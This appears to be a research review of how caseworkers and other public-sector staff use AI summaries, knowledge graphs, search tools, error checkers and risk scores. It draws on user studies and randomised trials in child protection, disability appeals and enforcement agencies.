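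Suppose two caseworkers and a model each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will be right 34.3 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two will be right 44.1 percent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). A majority vote is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. If all three always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right 70 percent of the time, the same as each of them alone.

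The benefit depends on each person answering before seeing the model's suggestion. In the SNAP experiment, the suggestion appeared beside the question, so a caseworker's answer was not independent of it. An agency could ask workers to record their own answers first, then either show them the suggestion or combine the answers by a fixed rule. This takes more staff time, especially if several people must answer, so it makes more sense for deciding whether to investigate a family than for a routine question about deductions.

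### Deciding from a summary

A generated summary can change a decision without recommending anything, but researchers have rarely tested this and usually grade the text instead. In Lin and colleagues' study, for example, clinicians checked summaries and judged whether an omission was meaningful, but not whether it would have changed a patient's treatment.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions about short descriptions of patients, and their decisions shifted when they read a language model's summary instead of the original. The summaries scored well on standard automated measures, but neither those scores nor how much the text had been shortened explained the shift. High scores on such measures are therefore not enough reason to approve a summarising tool, though a changed decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

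A limited search found no similar experiments with caseworkers. One would be fairly easy to run with the boy's file. Some caseworkers would get the whole file and half an hour to read it, some would get an accurate summary, and some would get a summary that left out his quietness at school or added that the home was clean and tidy. Each would choose the next step, and the researchers would compare these choices with those of experts who had read the whole file without a time limit.

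The break-even rule would apply to the results, with *q* as the share of summaries that contain no serious error. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 percent of caseworkers choose the right step from the full file, 80 percent from an accurate summary and 50 percent from a flawed one. The tool would then help if more than (70 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 67 percent, of its summaries were free of serious errors. The test needs the half-hour limit because, with unlimited time, caseworkers would do better from the full file, and the summary would be held to a standard that no busy office meets today.

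## How people use structured records, knowledge graphs and summaries

People who use a record, graph or summary decide which parts to read, what to look up and whether to check the source. Fieldwork and small user studies describe these habits, but few measure whether anyone made better decisions as a result.

### What workers did with England's standard form

By 2007, children's services in England and Wales were using a national computer system, the Integrated Children's System. Its designers wanted to make children safer by having every worker follow the same steps and leave a record managers could audit. A department had one day to choose a response to a referral and seven days to complete an initial assessment, which included seeing the child. The assessment form was usually ten pages long, with more than twenty free-text boxes on topics such as the child's "self-care skills" and the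 family's "social integration".

In *The Chiasmus of Design*, Wastell, White and Broadhurst describe what happened to that form in five local authorities. The research team spent about 240 days observing and analysing everyday work, held 10 focus groups and 60 interviews, and read case files.

In all five authorities, workers filled in the referral at the front and the outcome at the back but left out sections in between, which were about the child. When a researcher asked one social worker about the middle of the document, the worker replied, "What middle document?" Workers also pasted the same text into several boxes. Each child needed a separate record, so some workers wrote one account of "the children" general enough to fit every sibling. If the hungry boy had a cheerful little sister, such an account could easily leave out that he had gone quiet.

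The researchers read 65 children's records in one authority and struggled to form a picture of any child or family. The workers had written little, and each family's story was split across separate boxes.

One required question was "has the child been seen?" A manager told a social worker to answer yes and then explain that a teacher had seen the child. The answer was literally true, but anyone who read only that field would assume a social worker had made the visit. The system also locked entries after 24 hours. Workers then needed special permission to change them, so they rarely bothered to improve unclear wording. In the busiest teams, students sometimes wrote up cases they knew nothing about.

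The deadlines encouraged shortcuts before anyone opened the form. One team leader, who might have 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day, said the team was looking to close cases, not open them. Staff routinely treated anonymous reports as malicious. They closed referrals about children over 13 because they assumed that teenagers who had lived with a problem for years must be resilient. One authority answered the first two reports of domestic violence in a family with a letter and visited only after the third. In cases that were eventually opened, the researchers often found a series of earlier initial assessments, each more serious than the last.

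As a safer workaround, teams sometimes logged an assessment as complete to meet the target but kept the case open while they gathered more information. The child got more of the worker's attention, but the completion date in the database was false.

The study is strong evidence of how workers used the form, but weaker evidence for Wastell and colleagues' larger claim that the system increased the risk to children, because they did not count harm or compare these authorities with others that used a different system. The form also came with deadlines, targets and too few staff. Teams with fewer referrals and better resources relied less on risky shortcuts, so a shorter form alone might not have solved the problem.

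Other publications reached similar conclusions, but not independently. *Performing 'Initial Assessment'* (Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) and *When policy o'erleaps itself* (White, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) have overlapping authors. A later government-commissioned review, *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011), found that keeping records to prove compliance had become too dominant and left less time for families. White and Wastell sat on the group that advised the review on computer systems.

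Munro recommended abolishing the fixed timescales for assessments because they distorted practice, but did not want social workers to give up computers. According to Digital Health's *Munro review calls for new ICT systems* (2011), the review called for a new system, designed with social workers' help, that would support a "narrative" of the child's involvement with services.

### Searching what workers have already written

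In a report fourteen years later, Research in Practice described another way to deal with the same difficulty. It accepted that social workers naturally write in prose and that important information often gets lost in long case notes. Software that searches the notes by meaning could make them nearly as easy to use as structured fields.

North Yorkshire's search tool indexes every note, form and document in the file, then looks for passages related in meaning to the worker's question. A search for "instances of neglect" could find a note about an empty fridge, even if the word "neglect" doesn't appear in it.

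The council timed searches for a safety plan and found that the tool cut the average from three minutes to ten seconds. A worker who made ten such searches a day would save about 28 minutes. Some of that time would go on checking, since people using AI tools in other authorities said their work had shifted from entering information to verifying the software's output. The tool is also expensive to set up, because it has to process the whole database before anyone can search it.

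A safety plan is easy to search for because the worker usually knows that it exists and recognises it when it appears. But someone who searches for neglect and gets four notes can't tell whether the tool missed a fifth, and North Yorkshire's figures don't show how often the tool misses notes. A search also can't recover what nobody wrote down, so a better search engine would not have filled the empty middle pages in the files that Wastell and colleagues read.

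### A checker for draft disability decisions

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) instead uses structure to check a decision after someone has drafted it. The agency pays disability benefits to people who cannot work. Claimants it turns down can have a hearing before an agency judge, then ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision. Analysts read the case for the council and recommend what to do.

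These analysts once wrote free-form notes, and their work varied widely. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the electronic form that replaced the notes. Its questions follow a decision tree covering about 2,000 possible types of decision. The agency used the answers to identify which policies caused most errors and where, so it could retrain staff and rewrite unclear guidance. It found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent, and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right result.

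This form seems to have worked much better than the English one. A likely reason is that its questions followed steps the law already required analysts to take, such as deciding whether an impairment is severe. The English form asked for details that a social worker could rarely learn in one visit.

The agency then built Insight, a program that reads the text of a decision and flags about 30 kinds of possible error, including breaches of policy and contradictions. For instance, an adjudicator might accept that a woman can stand for only two hours a day, then find that she can work as a shop assistant. According to the Social Security Administration (2024), staff can fix such problems before the case moves to the next person. Insight doesn't recommend granting or refusing the benefit, and the adjudicator decides whether a flag matters.

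The fullest figures come from a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*. It reports SSA's own study of about 50,000 cases during the first five months in which all the Appeals Council's analysts could use Insight.

| | Analysts using Insight | Analysts not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
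| Cases sent back to the analyst for quality reasons | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Cases also took 4.7 fewer days on average with Insight. However, analysts chose whether to use it, and did so 55 to 60 percent of the time. If careful analysts were more likely to use it, or if analysts skipped it on difficult cases, some of the difference would have appeared without the program. A second study checked two types of flag and found that more than 86 percent of the flags raised were correct.

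Judges' offices also adopted Insight, hoping that the Appeals Council would send fewer decisions back. The SSA Office of the Inspector General could not determine whether this happened, because SSA had tracked too little information. SSA had also not asked its own policy department whether Insight's flags reflected policy correctly.

A program of this kind checks whether a decision is internally consistent and follows the rules. If the decision relies consistently on a medical report that is wrong, the program may find nothing to flag. A similar checker for the boy's file could flag that the form gives 9 March as the date the partner left while the note has only "a while ago", but the social worker would still have to ask the mother when he left.

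### Six intelligence analysts and 845 news reports

Most user studies of knowledge graphs involve people who investigate crime, security threats or technical data. In *VisPile*, Coscia and Endert (2025) tested a program that combines a graph with a language model. They designed it with US intelligence staff, then asked six professional analysts to explore 845 news reports about a disappearance on a fictional island. Each analyst used the program for an hour and talked through what they were doing.

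The analysts dragged reports into piles and could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long outdated, to summarise a pile, extract names or answer questions. The same model had built the graph. The program listed up to five facts at a time, each linked to the reports it came from.

The analysts mainly tried the features that let them avoid reading. One liked that there were "a lot of features for not reading documents". They all started with large piles of documents and split them up as they learned more. The graph was most useful for direct answers. Two of the six used it this way, and one said they would turn to it with a specific question about the documents.

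All six analysts were unsure whether to trust the output. The model gave a false name for an acronym in one session and inconsistent answers in another. When it did not find a fact, a third analyst could not tell whether the model had missed it or the documents did not contain it. Three analysts used a button that matched each sentence of the model's answer to the most similar sentence in the reports.

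Coscia and Endert's study shows which features experienced analysts use, but not whether those features helped them solve the case, because the researchers did not score the analysts' conclusions or give anyone the reports without the program.

### When a diagram makes a wrong answer convincing

People can also trust a graph more than they should. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) studies LinkQ, a program that lets people question a graph in ordinary language. A language model turns the question into a formal query, the database runs it, and the model summarises the results. The screen shows a diagram of the program's current step, a drawing of the query, and the results as a table or graph.

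The developers first used 120 questions, split evenly among five types, to compare LinkQ with the language model GPT-4 working alone. LinkQ answered 77.5 percent correctly and GPT-4 27.5 percent. LinkQ did best on comparisons (91.7 percent) and worst on questions that require something to meet two conditions (54.2 percent). A caseworker who asks which adult has lived at both of two addresses is asking a two-condition question.

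Fourteen practitioners then used LinkQ for 60 to 90 minutes each. They worked in AI and data science, mostly on cybersecurity, and all had some experience with knowledge graphs. They queried a general graph and a cybersecurity graph, and the researchers deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. Participants knew LinkQ would make mistakes, had watched it make one, and saw warning icons wherever the model had written something.

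Many participants still believed wrong answers. One got an answer from LinkQ that *Gladiator* had won the Academy Award for best picture in 2023. The participant remembered that the film was old, but suggested that its recent sequel might have won. When LinkQ wrongly found no security flaws in Google Chrome, another participant reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none. That participant took missing records to mean that there were no flaws, just as HMRC took missing records of return flights to mean that people had not returned.

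Seven participants followed links to the sources of an answer, five checked it against related facts in the graph, and four accepted answers without checking (some did more than one). People who knew graphs well studied the drawing of the query and generally trusted the result if the drawing looked right. One was certain of the answer before running the query. But a query can have the right structure and still start from the wrong entity. For example, "Partner, involved in, police call-out" is a sensible way to look for violence in the boy's home, but the result will be misleading if the query starts from his grandmother's partner.

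Li and colleagues attribute participants' false trust mainly to the diagram of the program's progress, which was also the participants' favourite feature. This is plausible, but nobody used a version without the diagram, and the researchers don't report what share of wrong answers people accepted, so the study doesn't establish how much of the false trust the diagram caused. It does establish that warnings and visible workings did not prevent that trust.

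Everyone preferred the table to the graph as their main view of the results. In an earlier survey, *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (Li, Appleby and Suh, 2024), 20 professionals had said they wanted extracts from the graph or tables alongside a written summary. People's stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what they will use.

### Police and a graph of phone messages

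A suspect's phone can hold more messages than investigators have time to read. In *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data*, Pozzi, Barbera and colleagues (2024) worked on two real Italian cases, a fraud case with 45,252 messages and a corruption case with 364,690, along with 6,273 audio files. Transcribing an hour of speech by hand could take up to eight hours.

The graph linked people, phone numbers, chats and messages. In the fraud case, the researchers ran the queries themselves and wrote a report answering the investigators' questions. In the corruption case, they added transcripts of voice messages and a program that looked for names in the text.

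The police supplied 30 search terms for the corruption case, and these matched 1,780 messages in 818 chats, counting repeats. A word search alone would leave an investigator with a lot to read. The graph can narrow the results, for example to messages that one person sent. This works well because the phone itself recorded the sender.

Names mentioned inside messages were much less reliable. The researchers marked the names, places, dates and sums of money in six chats by hand, and their program found only 35.1 percent of them, even counting partial matches. People in chats shorten names and ignore capital letters, and hurried caseworkers may do the same. An agency building a graph could probably rely on dates of birth and addresses from its structured records, but would need to check relationships that software extracts from notes.

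In one case, a suspect claimed to have arranged a meeting, and investigators asked the researchers to look for any trace of it on the phone. A message about the meeting would have supported him, but finding none would have proved little, since the two people might have arranged it by phone call. Software can also fail to load messages, and in the fraud case it successfully processed only 801 of 1,133 chats.

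Investigators liked the diagrams and said transcription could transform their work. They weren't worried by occasional mistakes, because they always checked the original audio. But their feedback came mainly from demonstrations and the written report. Querying the graph directly took expertise, so Pozzi and colleagues built a simpler interface, which the prosecutor and police used. The researchers did not measure whether anyone found evidence faster or missed less of it.

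### Which tool for which task

None of these studies compared caseworkers' answers when they saw the same file as a graph and as a summary. The recommendations below are therefore partly guesswork, and the last column shows which parts.

| Task | Tool to try first | What researchers observed | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a relative | Graph | Two of six VisPile analysts used the graph for direct answers | That it finds relatives a search or summary would miss |
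| Building a timeline | Structured record | No direct test | The whole comparison |
| Checking a claim | Search or link that leads to the source | Half of LinkQ's users followed links to sources; North Yorkshire's search found a plan in ten seconds | That checking leads caseworkers to the right conclusion |
| Grasping a new case | Summary | VisPile analysts used summaries to avoid reading | That caseworkers understand the case better |

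Suppose the boy can't stay at home and the worker needs a relative who could take him in. His aunt appears once in the file, in a two-year-old note about a birthday party. A summary would probably leave her out. A graph would list her beside the grandmother if the software had recognised her name and connected her to the right family. If the graph shows no aunt, the worker should still ask the mother whether he has one.

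Structured records are useful for timelines because software can sort dated entries instantly. A simple graph may have no dates, and a summary may change "a while ago" to "now". But a sorted record shows an accidental date, such as 9 March, as prominently as a real one, so each date should link to the note it came from.

A summary is the natural place to start on an unfamiliar case because it is the only one of the three that presents the case as a story. The English form split up much of the same information, and even researchers with time to read it could not form a picture of a family from it. The danger is that the reader goes no further than the summary. One VisPile analyst sensibly suggested extracting names and summarising events early on, and leaving specific questions for later. A caseworker could finish by opening the source of any statement that the decision depends on.

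The analyst studies apply best to connecting people across documents, such as finding out whether an adult in one household appears in another family's file. They have little relevance to judging whether a neglected child's care has improved enough, which depends on comparing descriptions of daily life over several months. The studies also used news reports, which usually give full names. A case note may identify someone only as "partner", so wrongly merging two people's records is a greater risk in casework.

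Most caseworkers also have less experience with graphs than any of these participants. The LinkQ users who knew least about graphs found the diagrams confusing and almost never inspected a query before running it. They preferred the chat window, and one wanted only an answer with a clickable source. Caseworkers may well feel the same. If so, a graph would be more useful as the data behind a search box than as a diagram on the screen.

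The experiment suggested earlier for summaries of the boy's file could settle much of this. Separate groups of caseworkers would get the same facts as a graph, a dated record or a summary. They would have half an hour and could open the original notes with one click. They would name every relative, put five events in order, say who reported that the partner had left, and then choose the next step. The researchers could also plant one wrong merge, one default date and one omission, and count how many people in each group opened the notes and found each error.

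## Randomised trials of algorithmic advice in working agencies

A risk score helped in two randomised trials in US child protection agencies, one in Colorado and one in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania agency did more for children with high scores, but the Colorado teams did not investigate those children any more often.

### Seventeen months of screening in Colorado

From November 2020 to March 2022, software in the Colorado county randomly assigned each newly reported household to one of two groups. The screening meeting was almost the same for both. A team member entered the referral number into the tool, which showed the children's scores for only one of the groups. Teams could ignore a score, but when one was available they wrote it in their notes at least 73 percent of the time.

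A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again, so Grimon and Mills could compare families whose scores were always available with those whose scores were never available. The adults in these households often change, so the software randomised mothers and put children in their mother's group. The main analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

| Outcome | Difference when the score was available | p-value |
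|---|---|---|
| Combined index of hospital harm | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injury | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | About 60% fewer | 0.004 |
| Children investigated | No clear change (about 30%) | – |
| Children reported again | No clear change | – |
| Children removed into foster care | No clear change | – |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The fall in the harm index, which averages the six kinds of hospital visit, just meets that standard. The fall is about a ninth of the gap between children the agency removed during the trial and other children.

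In earlier versions of the paper, the fall in injury visits was 29 percent, based on a smaller sample of 3,431 children in which visits fell by 0.06 per child from an average of 0.21. The 21 percent figure covers all 4,681 children and corresponds to a fall of 0.034 visits per child. The smaller sample left out the children referred last, which is arguably reasonable because they had little time to get hurt before the hospital records ended. Grimon and Mills now include them because they had not registered the exclusion before the trial.

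Several checks suggest that the fall in harm is real. If parents had become more afraid of hospitals, hospital visits of all kinds should have fallen, but the total barely changed. In 11 percent of cases in the group with scores, the team looked for a score but the software could not find one, and those children did no better than children in the other group.

The organisation running the software also accidentally overwrote some group assignments, and its correction moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. If none of these children had any harmful hospital visits, the estimated fall in the index would be 0.041, with a p-value of 0.10. If they had all done very badly, the estimated fall would be 0.14. Both assumptions are extreme, but the first shows that the outcomes of only 80 children could move the main result past the usual threshold for significance. The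 most impressive figure in the table, the fall in extreme harm, comes from an analysis that Grimon and Mills had not planned in advance.

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that about 20 fewer children ended up in the worst 1 percent, and they put the public cost of maltreatment at $62,500 or more per child. On those figures, the tool would pay for itself by preventing five cases. However, many of the children may already have been maltreated, so the public would have borne some of the cost anyway.

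### The same number of visits, but to different children

The teams became better at choosing whom to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose 20 of 100 children with high scores are in danger, and 5 of 100 children with low scores. The agency investigates 30 children from each group, whether or not it uses the scores. Without the scores, it reaches 8 of the 20 high-scoring children in danger and 2 of the 5 low-scoring ones. With the scores, it reaches 12 and 3, so the number of children in danger whom it misses falls from 15 to 10.

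Grimon and Mills looked for this pattern among the children whom teams screened out. These children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score had been available, although the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. Random assignment had made the groups with and without the score similar before screening, and the agency investigated none of the screened-out children. The most likely explanation is therefore that teams with the score screened out safer children.

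Evidence from the investigations fits this. Investigators found injuries on about 6 percent of the children they visited when the team had no score and 11 percent when it did. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

Among children who scored 16 to 20, teams without access to the scores tended to investigate those who had been to hospital less often in the previous six months, and not to investigate those who had been more often. With the scores, this tendency disappeared. The teams could not see medical records in either case, so something else in the discussion must have helped them identify the right children.

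Grimon and Mills think that the score let the teams concentrate on what was new. It summed up a family's history, which the teams would otherwise have had to piece together from several records in a few minutes. In the boy's case, a team without a score might spend most of its time working out what happened after the two earlier referrals for neglect. A team that sees a middling score could rely on it for the history and ask whether the bruise is a new kind of concern, and who has custody of him.

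The main evidence for this is a word search of the teams' notes. With the score available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", from 65 to 69 percent. The reduction in harm was also concentrated in difficult cases. The harm index was about 0.1 standard deviations lower with the score for the roughly half of children whose notes expressed uncertainty, and no different for the rest.

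The word search is a crude measure. "No new concerns" and "new injury" both count as attention to time, and "prior" could mean that the team was dwelling on the past. A statistical model applied to the notes predicted whether the team had seen a score only slightly better than chance. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have prompted teams to think about family history. A future trial could test this by giving some teams a score and others a short list of earlier referrals.

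### What the team knew and the score left out

In Colorado, the team and the model each had relevant information that the other lacked. The model had several hundred pieces of information about each household, but not the new allegation, because the county did not upload the hotline's text to the state computers that ran the model. The team heard the allegation in full and could also look up nearly all of the model's information, but not quickly.

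Suppose an agency receives 400 reports and can investigate 100. The figures below are invented.

| Family history | New call | Children | In danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Alarming | 100 | 40 |
| Long | Minor | 100 | 10 |
| Short | Alarming | 100 | 10 |
| Short | Minor | 100 | 2 |

A score based only on the history can't separate the first two rows, so a team that uses it to choose 100 of those 200 children will find about 25 in danger. A team that uses only the call can't separate the first row from the third, so it will also find about 25. A team that uses both will investigate the children in the first row and find 40.

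This works only if the team knows what the score contains. A worker who didn't know that it reflected past referrals might count the family's history twice, once in the score and again from the file. The Colorado workers had helped design the tool and knew what it left out. The agency also kept current concerns out of the model, partly to remind workers that their own judgement still mattered. By contrast, the caseworkers in the SNAP experiment read the same question as the chatbot and could not look anything up, so they had little information of their own to add.

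Grimon and Mills also describe the benefit with a small mathematical model. A child's true risk, *r*, varies around an average, *α*. The team perceives *m* = *r* + *ε*, where *ε* is random error. Its best estimate of the risk is a weighted average of what it perceives and what is typical:

estimate = (1 − *γ*) × *α* + *γ* × *m*

The weight *γ* is V(*r*) / (V(*r*) + V(*ε*)), where V means variance, a measure of spread. The larger the error, the more the team should rely on the average.

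Suppose the average risk is 10, risk and error both have a variance of 4, and one child's risk appears to be 16. The weight is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so the team's estimate is 13. If the score halves the variance of the error to 2, the weight rises to 4 / (2 + 4) = 0.67, the estimate rises to 14, and the variance of the team's remaining mistakes falls from 2 to 1.33. In the model, children come to harm when the team underestimates their risk, and the harm grows with the square of the underestimate. Avoiding a few large underestimates therefore prevents more harm than avoiding many small ones.

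The model assumes that the score reduces error, so it can't be used to prove that the score did. It predicts larger gains in groups where risk varies more, because the group's average risk is a poor guide to the risk of any one member.

The example with 400 children is also limited because it assumes that a team with access to the score would move all its visits to families with long histories. The Colorado teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, with or without the tool. This is partly because state law decides some cases regardless of the family's history, and many high-scoring children already had open cases or recent investigations. The teams seem to have used the score more as background for interpreting the call than as a reason to investigate.

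### Estimating what the score would have done alone

Grimon and Mills used the group whose scores were not shown to the teams to estimate what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone. They ranked these children by score, assumed that the agency investigated the top 30 percent, and compared this hypothetical decision for each child with the team's real one.

| Team's real decision | Score's imaginary decision | Harm used in the estimate |
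|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What actually happened |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | What actually happened |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | What actually happened, assuming the child needed no visit |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

The assumption in the third row is that whenever a team investigated a child whom the score would have passed over, the investigation did no good. This strongly favours the score, because it means the score alone can't do worse than the unaided teams.

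The fourth row depends on how much a visit would have helped, which nobody knows, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. If a visit lowers the harm index by 0.5, a child with an index of 2 moves to 1.5. A child with no harmful hospital visits is already at the minimum, so their index can't fall. More than half the children had no hospital visit of any kind after the referral, so even a large assumed benefit lowers the average only slightly.

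Teams with the score did better than this best case for the score alone if a visit lowers the index by less than 1 standard deviation. That limit is plausible because it is about twice the gap between children in foster care and the rest. But the teams' advantage could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the score helped the teams, but weaker evidence that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The estimate also assumes that a visit helps every child equally, which is unlikely.

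A less drastic change would be to leave most decisions to the teams but require an investigation above some score, as Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has done. Grimon and Mills estimated the benefit of such a rule by looking at children who scored 20 but whom the teams screened out. These children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no access to the score, but only about 0.1 above when they did. Requiring an investigation might therefore have helped a good deal in an office without the tool, but much less in one where teams were already using it.

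This second estimate avoids the assumption about what a visit achieves, but it measures how much harm remained, which is only an upper limit on what more visits could prevent. It also relies on a small number of children, and the difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.07.

Neither estimate rules out a better algorithm. Grimon and Mills also considered a hypothetical rule based on advance knowledge of which children would suffer the most harm. It outperformed the teams that had the score if a visit lowered the index by more than about 0.5. No real model could match such a rule, but one with richer data might come closer than this one did.

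### What 170 Black children can show

Grimon and Mills report that the score reduced racial disparities, but only 170 of the 4,681 children, less than 4 percent, were recorded as Black. Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with the same score. Across all scores, access to the tool reduced the gap by an estimated 13 points, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero.

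The clearer result is for children with below-average scores. Their gap was about 43 points without the tool and almost vanished with it, possibly because a low score prompted teams to compare a Black child with other low-risk children, not with a stereotype. But the analysis splits the 170 children into four groups, some with little more than 20 members. The result is no longer statistically significant when the analysis adds race from hospital records, or when it uses the full range of scores, as Grimon and Mills had planned before the trial.

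Differences in later harm are even harder to establish. The estimates suggest that the score reduced the gaps affecting Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children on food assistance by 55 to 82 percent, but any one of these reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that the four reductions taken together were highly statistically significant, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a problem with a statistical command.

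The researchers can say more about which children would have been investigated on the score alone, because this requires only the scores and the limit of 30 percent. Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams investigated. The estimates give no sign that the extra investigations would have made those children safer than they were when teams had the score.

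Overall, there is no sign that the tool made racial disparities worse, and some evidence that it reduced them. A trial in a county with more Black families could provide much stronger evidence.

### Northampton County's high scorers

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score for a random subset of referrals, alongside the usual records. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

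| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Effect on high-scoring children | No increase in investigations | More placements and services |
| Effect on later reports | No clear change | Fewer |
| Evidence on disparities | Possible reduction | No sign of an increase |

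The fall in later reports is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the Colorado hospital records, partly because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a neighbour might report. If placements account for much of the fall, the benefit to children depends on whether those placements were needed, which can't be determined from the score alone.

Differences between the tools are unlikely to explain why the two agencies responded so differently. Northampton County commissioned its tool from CSDA, the research centre that also built the Colorado one. Both tools give scores from 1 to 20 and predict whether a child will be removed from home, within one year in Northampton and within two in Colorado.

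A better explanation may be when workers saw the score. The Colorado teams had a new allegation and a yes-or-no decision that the law often dictated. Investigators, who had more freedom to recommend services or a placement, did not have the score. A Northampton supervisor who asked for closer scrutiny of a case may have had more influence over what happened next.

Office procedure could also push workers towards reports with high scores. LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports* describes the county's trial run of the tool, in which front-line screeners did not see the score. When a screener decided against investigating, a supervisor ran the report through the tool. If the score was 8 or lower, the supervisor could drop the matter without reading the file.

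Under that procedure, only children with scores of 9 or more are certain to get a second look. Suppose that screeners wrongly reject ten children with low scores and ten with high scores, and that a supervisor who reads a file spots half of these mistakes. If supervisors use the shortcut every time, they will catch five of the mistakes about high-scoring children and none of the others. The agency would then do more for high-scoring children even if no supervisor treated the score as a reason to act. If the randomised trial used this procedure or a similar one, much of the difference from Colorado would result from the rules about which files to read.

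Training and discussion may also have mattered. The Colorado teams had practised on cases where following the score would be wrong, and any member could point out that a high score came from an old problem, whereas a supervisor working alone has no colleague to do this.

An agency could distinguish between these explanations by showing every supervisor the same scores and varying at random whether supervisors may skip the file when a score is low. If high-scoring children received extra services only when supervisors could skip low-scoring files, the procedure would be responsible. If they received them either way, supervisors would be responding to the score itself.

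### When a trial has little contrast to measure

A trial can miss a real benefit if the two groups end up with similar treatment. According to Grimon and Mills, this was a weakness of an evaluation of a similar child protection tool by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022). The evaluation randomised by team and day, so a family could move from one group to the other if it was reported again.

If the tool has an even chance of being in use each day, half the families start without a score. If these families are reported twice more, three quarters will have had a score by the third report, because only one in four will miss it both times (0.5 × 0.5). The trial can still compare first decisions, but the two groups grow more alike with each new report, so it has little statistical power to detect an effect on later harm. In the Colorado trial, the average child had about 2.2 referrals, so it mattered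 that households stayed in their original group.

Workers can also remove the contrast by ignoring the tool. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes an experiment in Swiss employment offices. A statistical system predicted how each jobseeker would fare in each available programme and identified the most promising one. This is closer to what a caseworker needs than a forecast of who will stay unemployed. Half the caseworkers in the pilot offices, chosen at random, had access to the system. They kept full discretion and largely ignored the predictions, so the experiment could not show whether following them would have helped jobseekers.

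The Colorado teams had just as much freedom, but looking up the score was a regular step in their meeting. One person, usually the supervisor, opened the tool and read out the result. The workers had also helped design the tool. These conditions may explain why the teams used it, although no trial has varied them.

The Swiss result means that an agency needs to measure whether caseworkers look at a tool before it concludes that the tool's advice is useless. It is not a reason to force caseworkers to follow predictions, since the Colorado teams did not simply follow theirs and the children still seem to have benefited.

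### What managers in Peru knew about their staff

Agencies can also use algorithms to assign cases to staff. Peru's environmental enforcement agency tried this in 2023, when it had a large backlog of cases against companies. The work resembles social services casework in some ways, since an analyst reads a file, works through several legal stages and writes a reasoned decision. Once the agency has notified a company of the charges, it normally has nine months to finish the case and can extend this once by up to three months. If it runs out of time, it must close the case.

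Managers had always assigned cases to analysts, and some analysts ended up with far more work than others. The agency built a program to distribute cases more evenly and prioritise those close to their deadline. The program used each case's complexity to estimate how many days it would need at each stage, then filled each analyst's list up to a fixed capacity. The agency simulated many allocations and used the one with the highest projected output.

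In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Each analyst's list of cases came from either a manager or the program, chosen at random. Analysts with managers' lists finished about 40 percent of their cases on time. The share was about 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the program's lists, and the gap grew as the backlog built up. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so the managers had not gained speed by lowering quality.

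The program lacked information that the managers had, because it was not in the agency's database. The managers knew from daily contact who wrote well, who understood the law in a particular industry and who was reliable under pressure, and they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The agency also hired dozens of temporary staff to clear the backlog. It had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program in June, so the program was filling lists for people nobody could identify.

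An invented example shows why an even split can be slower. An experienced analyst needs 20 days for a complex case and 10 for a simple one, while a new analyst needs 50 and 12. They have 80 working days to finish four cases of each kind. If a manager gives all the complex cases to the experienced analyst and all the simple ones to the new analyst, they finish on time, in 80 and 48 days respectively.

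A program that uses only the average times, 35 days for a complex case and 11 for a simple one, would calculate that the manager's plan gives one analyst 140 days of work and the other 44. To balance the load, it would assign each analyst two cases of each kind, an estimated 92 days apiece. The experienced analyst would finish in 60 days, but the new one would need 124 and would miss the deadline on at least one case.

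Private information explains both the benefit in Colorado and the result in Peru. The Colorado score gave the team more information, and they could still use everything they already knew. The Peruvian program replaced the managers, so the agency lost their knowledge. A children's services department that automated its allocations could make the same mistake, for instance by giving the boy's case to the worker with the fewest cases when his grandmother already trusted a colleague.

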